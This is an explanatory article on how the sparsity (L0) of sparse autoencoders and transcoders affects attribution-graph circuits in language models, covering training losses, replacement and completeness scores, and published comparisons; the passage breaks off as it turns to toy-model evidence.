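# How the sparsity of a learned dictionary affects the circuits read from it

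## What is a learned dictionary, and how is a circuit read from it?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. One of its main tools for large language models is the learned dictionary, a set of directions found by training. Weighted sums of these directions approximate the numbers inside the model, with only a few directions in use at a time. Each learned unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Researchers label a latent, for example as "Texas" or "inside an acronym", by looking at the text on which it is active. They then trace how the active latents on a prompt affect each other and the model's next word. The resulting diagram is called a circuit and serves as the explanation of the behaviour.

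The L0 of a dictionary is the average number of latents active per token (a word or piece of a word). A low L0 means a sparse dictionary. Whoever trains the dictionary chooses the L0, usually between a few dozen and a few hundred. The total number of latents, called the width, ranges from tens of thousands into the millions.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use neurons to transform each token's vector separately. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand an MLP layer by studying its neurons one at a time.

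The leading account of this is superposition. A network in superposition represents more features (concepts or directions that the model itself uses) than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write the hidden vector as

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the current input and $w_i$ is its direction. The number of features $d$ exceeds the number of dimensions $m$. Since $m$ dimensions hold at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, some of the $w_i$ overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up part of whatever else is present. This is interference.

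Interference between features is tolerable when the features are rare. For example, two features can share one dimension, with one written as a positive number and the other as a negative one. If they almost never occur together, the sign shows which one is present. A decoder that clips negative values to zero (the ReLU function) then recovers both almost perfectly. A purely linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the two are.

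Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several features even without superposition, when the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but lie at an angle to the neuron axes. In both cases the goal is to find the feature directions, and nobody has a list of the true ones. A latent is therefore an estimate of a feature, and it may be a bad one. The survey cites work in which dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting point.

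### The sparse autoencoder

The simplest dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reads a vector of activations and tries to reproduce the same vector. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take this form as their baseline:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, $z$ holds one number per latent, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each latent has one row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$, which determines how active it is, and one column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation vector has dimensions. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on it with 32,768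 latents. For GPT-4, they used up to 16 million.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active.

### Setting the number of active latents

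Researchers want to limit the L0, the number of active latents. Minimising this count directly is computationally intractable (NP-hard), and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the L1 penalty as the classical relaxation of that problem. The penalty removes weak latents, as intended, but it also shrinks the strong ones. Suppose a latent has a decoder direction of length 1 and its best activation for reconstruction is $a$. Minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent whose best activation is 4 is set to 3.5, and one whose best activation is 0.4 is set to zero. Gao and colleagues confirmed the shrinkage in trained SAEs by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents and then re-optimising the activation values, which rose on average in the L1-trained dictionaries.

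A tanh penalty comes closer to counting active latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the circuit method described below, gives each latent a penalty of $\lambda \tanh(c \cdot \|W_{dec,i}\| \cdot a_i)$, where $a_i$ is the latent's activation and $c$ is a second setting. The tanh function flattens out near 1, so a strongly active latent gets about the same penalty whether its activation is 10 or 20, and the penalty does little to shrink that activation. The formula includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors long.

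The same dictionaries replace the ReLU with an activation function called JumpReLU, which leaves inputs above a threshold $\theta$ unchanged and sets those below it to zero. A latent's activation is therefore either zero or greater than $\theta$.

TopK removes the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the L0 is $k$ by construction. Its known defect is that latents can die, meaning that they stop reaching the top $k$, receive no more training signal, and never become active again. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they did nothing to prevent it, and reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE with a better initialisation and an extra loss term for dead latents. They also say that using exactly $k$ latents for every token is probably not ideal, because some tokens take more latents to describe than others. BatchTopK relaxes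 this constraint. In the version described in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training keeps the $kB$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so the number of latents can vary between tokens. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the finished dictionary behaves like a JumpReLU one.

Whoever trains the dictionary chooses its L0, directly with TopK and BatchTopK or indirectly through the coefficient on a sparsity penalty.

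### Transcoders: imitating a computation

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point, but a circuit must also describe how one representation affects a later one. Suppose one SAE is applied to the residual stream before an MLP layer and another is applied after it. A latent in the first affects a latent in the second through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection depends on the input.

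*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt may show that this latent activates a later one. It cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish surname latent fails to activate it on other prompts.

Their answer is the transcoder. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output. The loss compares $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ with the transcoder's prediction and adds a sparsity penalty as before. Because the transcoder stands in for the whole layer, nothing nonlinear remains between a latent in one layer and the encoder of a latent in a later one (leaving attention and normalisation aside for now). The contribution of latent $i$ to latent $j$ is then a product:

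$$\text{contribution} = \underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the earlier latent and $e_j$ the encoder direction of the later one. The second factor comes straight from the learned weights and holds for every prompt. Transcoders do not seem to pay for this in legibility. When Dunefsky and colleagues labelled 50 random latents of each kind without knowing which was which, they judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, a difference too small to rank the two.

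A transcoder that writes only to the layer it replaces is a per-layer transcoder (PLT). Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is a sum over everything written from below:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

CLTs are meant to produce shorter circuits. Models often repeat and amplify the same information over many layers, and PLTs represent it with a chain of near-identical latents where a CLT can use one. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps in the PLT graph and 2.3 in the CLT graph. For a model of $L$ layers, however, a CLT has about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a full set of PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that a CLT's shortcuts across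 layers give it a causal structure that the original model does not have.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how the active latents influence each other and the output. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

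Researchers first replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders. The result, called the replacement model, only approximates the original. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built from the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained matched the original's most likely next token on half of their test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and token. Each correction becomes an error node in the graph. Error nodes affect later nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. With these corrections, the output matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt.

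Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The input to every latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each edge of the graph is one of these contributions, equal to the activation of the source multiplied by the weight between source and target. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what attention moved from one token to another but not why the attention heads attended to those tokens. For prompts where the reason matters most, such as multiple-choice questions, they found their graphs close to useless.

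Some invented numbers for the Dallas prompt make the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a latent labelled "say Austin" receives these inputs:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" (places) | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 32% |
| "Texas" (state government) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20% |
| "say a capital" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 24% |
| "American football" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4% |
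| Error node | – | – | 1.0 | 20% |

The edges into "say Austin" add up to 5.0, which is above its threshold, so the latent is active at 5.0. Its weight to the output word "Austin" is 0.8, so that edge is 4.0. The token "Dallas" adds another 1.0 directly to the output through a memorised shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route in the real model. Further back, "Dallas" supplies all the input of the first Texas latent and the football latent, and three quarters of the input of the second Texas latent. Another error node supplies the remaining quarter. The token "capital" supplies all the input of "say a capital".

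Edges measure direct effects only. To rank nodes by their total effect, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the inputs of each node so that they sum to 1. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $A$, the sum over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Doing this by hand means multiplying the shares along each path. "Say Austin" carries 0.8 of the influence on the output. The first Texas latent carries 0.8 × 0.32, about 0.26, and the football latent carries 0.8 × 0.04, about 0.03. When the influence is traced all the way back, 80% of it ends at the words of the prompt and 20% at the two error nodes. The 80% is the graph's replacement score, a common measure of how much of the computation a dictionary has captured.

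A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. The usual setting keeps the top nodes that hold about 80% of the influence, then the edges that hold about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the nodes tenfold and the edges five-hundredfold. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, but the choice greatly affects the size of the graph. For one acronym prompt, the graph had 236 nodes at a setting of 95%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%. In the Dallas example, a setting of 98% would remove only the football latent, while 80% would also remove the second Texas latent.

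The remaining graph is still crowded, so researchers group latents that play the same role into supernodes. The two Texas latents become one supernode, with a combined edge of 2.6 into "say Austin". Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand because they found no automatic method that produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. The familiar diagram, Dallas → Texas → Austin, shows supernodes, so it depends on a judgement about which latents belong together.

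The finished graph describes the replacement model, so claims about the original model have to be tested in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas latents and saw the Texas latents weaken, while the "say a capital" latents changed little. They then suppressed the Texas latents and switched on California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The second result is stronger evidence because it confirmed a predicted change in the output several steps later, which could have failed to appear. With attention frozen, a direct edge between two latents will nearly always pass an intervention test, because the test repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge.

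They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. Even a successful graph covers only one prompt. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms.

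The procedure also works with PLTs and on open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ran it on the Qwen-3 models, using PLTs with 163,840 latents per layer and the same 80% and 98% thresholds. Each graph took between a few seconds and a minute or two to produce.

### Three ways to make a circuit sparser

A researcher who finds the Dallas graph too cluttered can simplify it in three ways. Each can remove the football latent from the graph, but they differ in what else they change.

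**Training a new dictionary at a lower L0** learns every encoder and decoder direction from scratch, so the researcher has to label the latents again. The football latent may have no counterpart in the new dictionary. The two Texas latents may also be replaced by a single Texas latent, or by one that mixes Texas with something that often appears beside it.

**Raising the cutoff of an existing dictionary**, with a higher threshold or a smaller $k$, does not change its directions. With a cutoff of 1.0, the football latent (activation 0.5) no longer activates. The other latents do not change, because the error nodes keep every layer's output equal to its real value. The football latent's contribution of 0.2 moves into an error node, and the replacement score falls from 0.80 to about 0.77.

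How well a dictionary tolerates a change in sparsity after training depends on how it was trained. Gao and colleagues found that a TopK dictionary still gives usable reconstructions when $k$ drops below its training value, but gets substantially worse when $k$ rises well above it. With L1-trained dictionaries, a mild penalty in training followed by a harder cutoff sometimes beat a strong penalty from the start, presumably because the mild penalty shrinks activations less. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) reports more trouble with lowering $k$. As they reduced $k$ in SAEs trained at $k = 128$ on Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model, more and more latents became almost dead, active less than once in 100,000 tokens. To fix this, they averaged the reconstruction loss over every budget from 1 to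 128 during training. The resulting SAE matched or beat separately trained ones across that range, so a researcher could vary the L0 and keep the same set of directions.

**Pruning the finished graph** removes latents from the drawing without changing the directions or the activations. The football latent is still active and still part of the calculation. Pruning removes latents that matter little to this particular output, whereas a cutoff removes latents with low activation, using the same threshold on every prompt. If the football latent had a weight of 4 instead of 0.4, its edge into "say Austin" would be 2.0, larger than any in the table. Pruning would then keep the latent, although the raised cutoff would still delete it.

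Practitioners normally combine training and pruning. Contributors to the joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath pruned graphs from CLTs of different L0 by different amounts and compared the results at equal final size. Unpruned graphs from very sparse dictionaries did poorly, and so did heavily pruned graphs from dense ones. The contributors estimate that the L0 in training should be about 5 to 10 times the L0 wanted after pruning. This estimate is for capturing as much influence as possible in a graph of a given size, and it leaves open whether graphs on either side of the optimum would lead to the same explanation.

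The L0 values in published work were also chosen for practical reasons. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for the low hundreds because early trials suggested that such values gave interpretable results in their graph interface. Their largest dictionaries had an L0 of 88 for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku. This is a sensible working rule, but it favors graphs that people can read and doesn't estimate how many features the model uses on a token. The Sacramento experiment is good evidence that something like a Texas step exists in Haiku itself. It doesn't show whether that step is one thing or several, whether other steps lie between Dallas and Austin, or whether the same researchers would have arrived at the same diagram using a dictionary with an L0 of 30 or 1,000. If L0 is a free choice, it is unclear which parts of the explanation come from the model and which come from that choice.

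## What is lost when fewer latents may be active?

A dictionary with a lower L0 uses fewer directions to build each vector, so its approximation is worse and more of the model's computation ends up in error nodes. Researchers measure how much worse by training several dictionaries of the same type at different L0s and plotting the error of each against its L0. They also use these tradeoff curves to compare types of dictionary, preferring the type with the lower error at the same L0. Common measures of error sometimes rank the same dictionaries differently, so the comparison depends on which measure they use.

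### Measuring the approximation

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares a dictionary's squared error with that of a trivial baseline, which always predicts the average vector:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|_2^2}$$

Here $y$ is the vector to reproduce, $\hat{y}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of $y$ over the data. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting $\bar{y}$. Some papers call this the normalised mean squared error. The largest dictionaries of Ameisen and colleagues had an error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model, at an L0 of 88, and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at an L0 of 235. The Haiku dictionary had a larger error even with more active latents, so an L0 that is high enough for one model may be too low for another.

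FVU counts an error in the same way whether or not later layers use the missing part. To measure the effect on the model's behaviour, researchers patch the reconstruction into the model and compare its next-token probabilities with the original ones. The KL divergence does this for the whole distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $P(v)$ is the original model's probability for token $v$ and $Q(v)$ is the patched model's. Suppose the original gives "Austin" 80% and the patched model gives it 60%, with the other tokens sharing the rest in unchanged proportions. The KL divergence is then $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.4)$, or about 0.09. A related measure, delta loss, looks only at the token that actually comes next in the text. If that token is "Austin", the loss rises by $\ln(0.8/0.6)$, about 0.29.

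*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), the technical paper on Google DeepMind's open dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, reports both FVU and delta loss. The SAEs had roughly the same FVU on the residual stream as on MLP and attention outputs, but those on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more. This is expected, because the residual stream carries everything that later layers read, while an MLP output is only one addition to it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) also found that MLP layers reduced to their most active neurons, with a small trained correction, had a higher FVU than transcoders but still changed the model's output less, as measured by KL.

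### How error nodes lower the score of a graph

FVU and KL are averages over many texts. To judge a graph for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use the replacement score and the completeness score. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write both in terms of the matrices from the Dallas example, where $A$ holds the rescaled edges and $B$ the influence summed over all paths. Let $E$ be the set of prompt tokens, $F$ the set of active latents and $t$ the output. The replacement score is the influence that starts at the tokens:

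$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}$$

The completeness score first takes, for each node $v$, the share of its direct input that does not come from an error node:

$$f_v = \sum_{u \in E \cup F} A_{v,u}$$

It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

The sum covers the latents and the output itself, which has a weight of 1.

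The Dallas graph had a replacement score of 0.80. Raising the activation cutoff to 2.5 would silence the second Texas latent (activation 2.0) and the football latent (0.5). Their contributions to "say Austin", 1.0 and 0.2, would move into the error node, which already supplied 1.0. Error would then make up 2.2 of the 5.0 units of input, or 44%.

| Node | Influence on output | Error-free input before | Error-free input after |
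|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| "say Austin" | 0.800 | 80% | 56% |
| "Texas" (places) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| "say a capital" | 0.192 | 100% | 100% |
| "Texas" (state government) | 0.160 | 75% | removed |
| "American football" | 0.032 | 100% | removed |

"Say Austin" carries 0.8 of the influence on the output, so the error node now accounts for 0.8 × 0.44, or about 0.35, of that influence, and the replacement score falls from 0.80 to 0.65. The completeness score falls only from 0.92 to 0.84, because most of the remaining nodes still have clean inputs. The model's answer has not changed, but the researcher can trace less of it back to the prompt.

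The replacement score falls faster than the completeness score because errors compound along a path. In a simple chain where every node gets 20% of its input from an error node, the completeness score is 0.80 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.80 for one step, 0.64 for two and 0.41 for four.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example that fits this pattern. On one prompt, a CLT graph and a PLT graph had nearly equal completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but the CLT graph's replacement score was 0.61 and the PLT graph's was 0.37. On the capital-city prompt from the previous section, the average path was 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLT. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores. This check is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that most of the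 CLT's advantage here came from shorter paths rather than cleaner steps.

Replacement scores for models of different depth are therefore hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, reports that CLTs for GPT-2 and the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B typically explain 70–80% of the variance, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. Zhuo and colleagues explained a similar share of the variance, about 73%, on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, but their best replacement score was 0.617. The prompts and L0s also differed, so depth is only one possible explanation for the lower score.

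### How steep the tradeoff is

In a joint report from August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues compared PLTs and CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained dictionaries at a range of L0s, built unpruned attribution graphs, and plotted replacement score against L0. CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs at the same L0, even with equal numbers of parameters, although Lindsey and colleagues describe the PLTs as not dramatically worse. The activation function mattered less. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all gave reasonable results, with JumpReLU slightly ahead for CLTs.

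Reconstruction error and replacement score were closely correlated on both models. This is useful because nobody has a good way to train for the replacement score itself. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise it directly but found the results unstable and noisy, so reconstruction error is still used as a proxy.

Zhuo and colleagues trained separate CLTs on Qwen3-8B, with an average of 5 to 20 active latents per layer, and found that FVU was proportional to $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is that average. Doubling the number of active latents therefore lowers the FVU by about 9% of its value, for example from 27% to about 25%. Reducing the average from 20 active latents per layer to 5 raises the FVU by about a fifth.

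The loss from a lower L0 is therefore gradual, at least over this range. A power law has no bend where extra active latents suddenly stop helping, so the curve does not point to a particular L0. A wider dictionary can also make up for a lower L0. In the same experiments, FVU was proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of latents per layer. If both laws hold together, halving the L0 and making the dictionary about 1.75 times as wide leaves the FVU unchanged. Two dictionaries with equal errors may thus divide the model's activations quite differently, and the tradeoff plot would not show the difference. A better position on the plot also does not establish that a dictionary's latents match the model's own features.

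### Where the active latents are

Error averaged over layers can hide large differences between them. With exactly 10 active latents in each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, the FVU was 5–12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues therefore proposed Cross-Layer TopK, which ranks the latents of all layers together and keeps the 360 highest for each token. That is still an average of 10 per layer, but the split between layers is learned in training. The resulting CLT used 12 to 14 latents in most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one, on average, in the last layer.

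They compared it with three other CLTs of the same width, using the same 100 prompts for every graph score:

| CLT type | Active latents per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

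Cross-Layer TopK did best on every measure. Among the other dictionaries, those with worse FVU had better replacement scores. The JumpReLU dictionary had the worst FVU by a clear margin but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active latents, which give influence more routes through the graph that avoid error nodes.

That explanation does not cover the BatchTopK dictionary. It had 71 fewer active latents than Per-Layer TopK and a higher FVU, yet the two replacement scores were practically equal. Unlike the other three, Per-Layer TopK could not move latents towards the middle layers. Errors are largest in layers 15 to 19 and affect every path through them, so a few extra latents there may help a graph more than the average FVU suggests. Zhuo and colleagues did not test this separately. The comparison does show that neither L0 nor FVU is enough to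 predict how complete a graph will be.

The reallocation in Cross-Layer TopK also made reconstruction of the last nine layers worse than with Per-Layer TopK, by up to 2.2 percentage points, although it improved reconstruction of 27 earlier layers. A researcher studying how the model produces its final wording might prefer Per-Layer TopK's even allocation.

### Training denser and pruning the rest

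All these scores are for unpruned graphs, which are too large to read. Pruning lowers the scores further, because the latents it removes count as error. On the acronym prompt from the previous section, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The drop from 0.87 to 0.70 is far larger than any difference in completeness between the four CLTs in the table above. For a graph of readable size, pruning may lower completeness more than a moderate change in L0 does.

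This cost is already included in the previous section's estimate that the L0 in training should be about 5 to 10 times the L0 wanted after pruning. Whenever Lindsey and colleagues pruned a latent, they added its contribution to the error node at the same layer and token, then recomputed the replacement score. This makes pruning and sparser training comparable, because a contribution counts as error whether pruning removed it or the dictionary never captured it. For a graph with 20 latents per token, the estimate means training at an L0 of 100 to 200 and pruning 80–90% of the active latents.

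Starting with a denser dictionary probably helps because training and pruning select latents for different purposes. Training favors latents that help reproduce the whole output of an MLP layer, averaged over all kinds of text, but much of that output doesn't affect the next word of a particular prompt. If only 20 latents can be active, some will represent parts of the output that don't matter for the answer. With 150 active, the relevant latents are more likely to be among them, and pruning can pick them out because it ranks latents by their influence on the answer. The advantage disappears when the dictionary is too dense, presumably because it spreads each contribution over many weak latents and heavy pruning removes most of them.

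The factor of 5 to 10 is a rough estimate from small models. The best ratio for a model such as Haiku could differ.

### When better reconstruction does not give a better circuit

The correlation between reconstruction error and replacement score holds across dictionaries of the same design. Some changes of design improve one without the other. A skip connection is an example. It adds a plain linear map from the layer's input to its output, alongside the latents:

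$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

The skip connection's linear map has no sparsity penalty and does not count towards the L0. It reproduces the linear part of the MLP layer, so the latents only need to reproduce the rest. In the joint report's sweep, skip connections lowered the reconstruction error of PLTs at every L0. On GPT-2, replacement scores were generally lower with skip connections, except for very sparse dictionaries. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections gave some benefit, but the score was still worse than that of an ordinary transcoder with the same reconstruction error.

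The contributors' explanation is that a skip connection passes on everything in its input, including the errors of earlier layers. Reconstruction error credits the dictionary with all of that output, whereas the replacement score credits only the part that came from earlier latents or the prompt and counts the rest as error carried deeper into the network.

McDougall and colleagues viewed skip connections more favourably. They built graphs for Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" and counted how many latents it took to reach a given share of the total influence. Both transcoders and CLTs needed fewer with skip connections. Google DeepMind's release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, describes the connections as "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for circuit work. This is true of the reconstruction curves, but the evidence about graphs comes from one prompt and uses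 latent counts rather than replacement scores. The joint report's sweep is the better guide to replacement scores, and its results differ between two models, so the effect probably depends on the model.

Training on the model's output can also separate the two measures. In end-to-end fine-tuning, researchers take a finished dictionary and train it briefly on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence. McDougall and colleagues write the loss as

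$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \beta\,\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The factor $\alpha$, which training treats as a constant, scales the KL term to the same size as the reconstruction error (MSE). The researcher then sets the balance between them with $\beta$. Lindsey and colleagues weighted the two terms equally on GPT-2, using PLTs with skip connections and replacing all the MLP layers at once. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, so the replacement model imitated the original much better. The average FVU rose only slightly, from 0.226 to 0.23, and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

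A drop of 0.018 in one experiment is weak evidence that fine-tuning harms circuits, but much stronger evidence that a 40% cut in KL need not improve them. KL is measured on the replacement model running without corrections, where a later transcoder can learn to compensate for an earlier one's errors. This brings the final output closer to the original model's without making any single layer a better copy of its MLP. An attribution graph, by contrast, starts from the original model's activations and includes a correction at every layer, so this compensation does not improve it. The contributors suggest that weighting reconstruction error more heavily might have preserved the score, but they did not pursue this.

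### Comparing L0s between papers

With a sparsity penalty, the researcher sets a coefficient and measures the L0 after training. The same coefficient can give very different L0s. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders on image-generation models, which process image patches and prompt tokens in two separate streams. They used the same coefficient for the image stream of every model. The resulting L0s ranged from 137 to 584 across layers of FLUX.1 dev, and from 867 to 2,986 across layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the densest transcoder had about 12% of its latents active at a time.

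The cause was that latent activations on Stable Diffusion were about a tenth the size of those on FLUX. Mazur and colleagues divided the reconstruction error by the variance of the MLP output, so that term did not depend on the overall scale of a model's activations, but they did not rescale the L1 penalty. If every activation is ten times smaller, the normalised error stays the same and the penalty shrinks to a tenth, which leaves far more latents active. The Stable Diffusion transcoders also had much lower errors, 1.3–6.2% against 4–23% for FLUX. At least part of that difference comes from the extra active latents. A reader who assumed that equal coefficients meant equal sparsity would instead conclude that Stable Diffusion is easier to approximate.

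Even within one model, the coefficient predicts L0 poorly. Transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, a faster version of FLUX.1, had L0s from 82 to 605 across the layers of the image stream. In one text-stream layer, a transcoder that received the current image-generation step as an extra input had an L0 of 23, compared with 109 without that input at the same coefficient and error.

Methods that target a specific L0 can also miss it. Zhuo and colleagues wanted 360 active latents in all four of their CLTs. The JumpReLU dictionary stopped at 452 because its penalty, which grew with the squared distance from the target, was too weak near 360 to lower L0 further. The BatchTopK dictionary had 360 during training but 289 afterwards because its fixed thresholds were too high. Each latent's threshold came only from batches in which that latent had been active, and these tend to be batches in which it was unusually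 active. Comparisons between papers are meaningful only if they use the L0 measured on the finished dictionaries.

An L0 figure should also state whether it covers one layer or the whole model. The 360 latents on Qwen3-8B are spread over 36 layers, whereas a PLT's L0 normally refers to a single layer. A full set of PLTs with an L0 of 10 would therefore also have 360 latents active on that model, and a set with an L0 of 100 would have 3,600.

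### The choices in Gemma Scope 2

Most researchers do not train their own dictionaries, so they can only choose among the L0 values that others have released. Gemma Scope 2 is one of the largest collections, with SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind sorts the single-layer dictionaries into three bands of L0: "small" (10–20), "medium" (30–60) and "big" (90–150). It does not list an exact L0 for each dictionary.

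There are fewer sparsity levels to choose from for circuits than for single latents. Tracing a circuit requires a transcoder at every layer, and the complete sets come with a target L0 of either 10 or 100. The medium band is available at only four layers of each model. CLTs are available only for the two smallest models, with targets of 50 and 150. Google DeepMind recommends the medium band for finding latents linked to a behaviour and the complete transcoder sets for circuits, but it doesn't specify an L0 for the complete sets.

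By the joint report's estimate, a transcoder set with an L0 of 100 suits a pruned graph that keeps 10 to 20 latents per token in each layer, while a set with an L0 of 10 would be best for a graph that keeps only one or two. The latents in a denser set also seem to be nearly as easy to interpret. McDougall and colleagues had a language model describe latents from residual stream SAEs on Gemma 3 1B and then use each description to predict where the latent would be active. SAEs with a higher L0 reconstructed activations better, and their latents scored about as well on this test.

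In these results, a low L0 makes the unpruned graph smaller but does not make its latents noticeably easier to describe. The test is limited because a latent can have a clear description without corresponding to anything the model uses as a unit, and because the sets at L0 values of 10 and 100 come from separate training runs, each with its own directions.

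## Is there a correct L0?

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that the correct L0 is the number of features a model represents on an average token, and that a dictionary trained at a different L0 learns wrong directions. The tradeoff curves in the previous section instead treat L0 as a free choice. Most of the paper's evidence comes from toy models, which use artificial data built from features the researcher defines. The researcher can therefore compare every latent with the feature it should have found, and the true L0 is the average number of features present in the data.

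### How a low L0 mixes correlated features

The smallest of these toy models has five features, whose directions are perpendicular in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is present in 40% of the inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are not correlated with each other.

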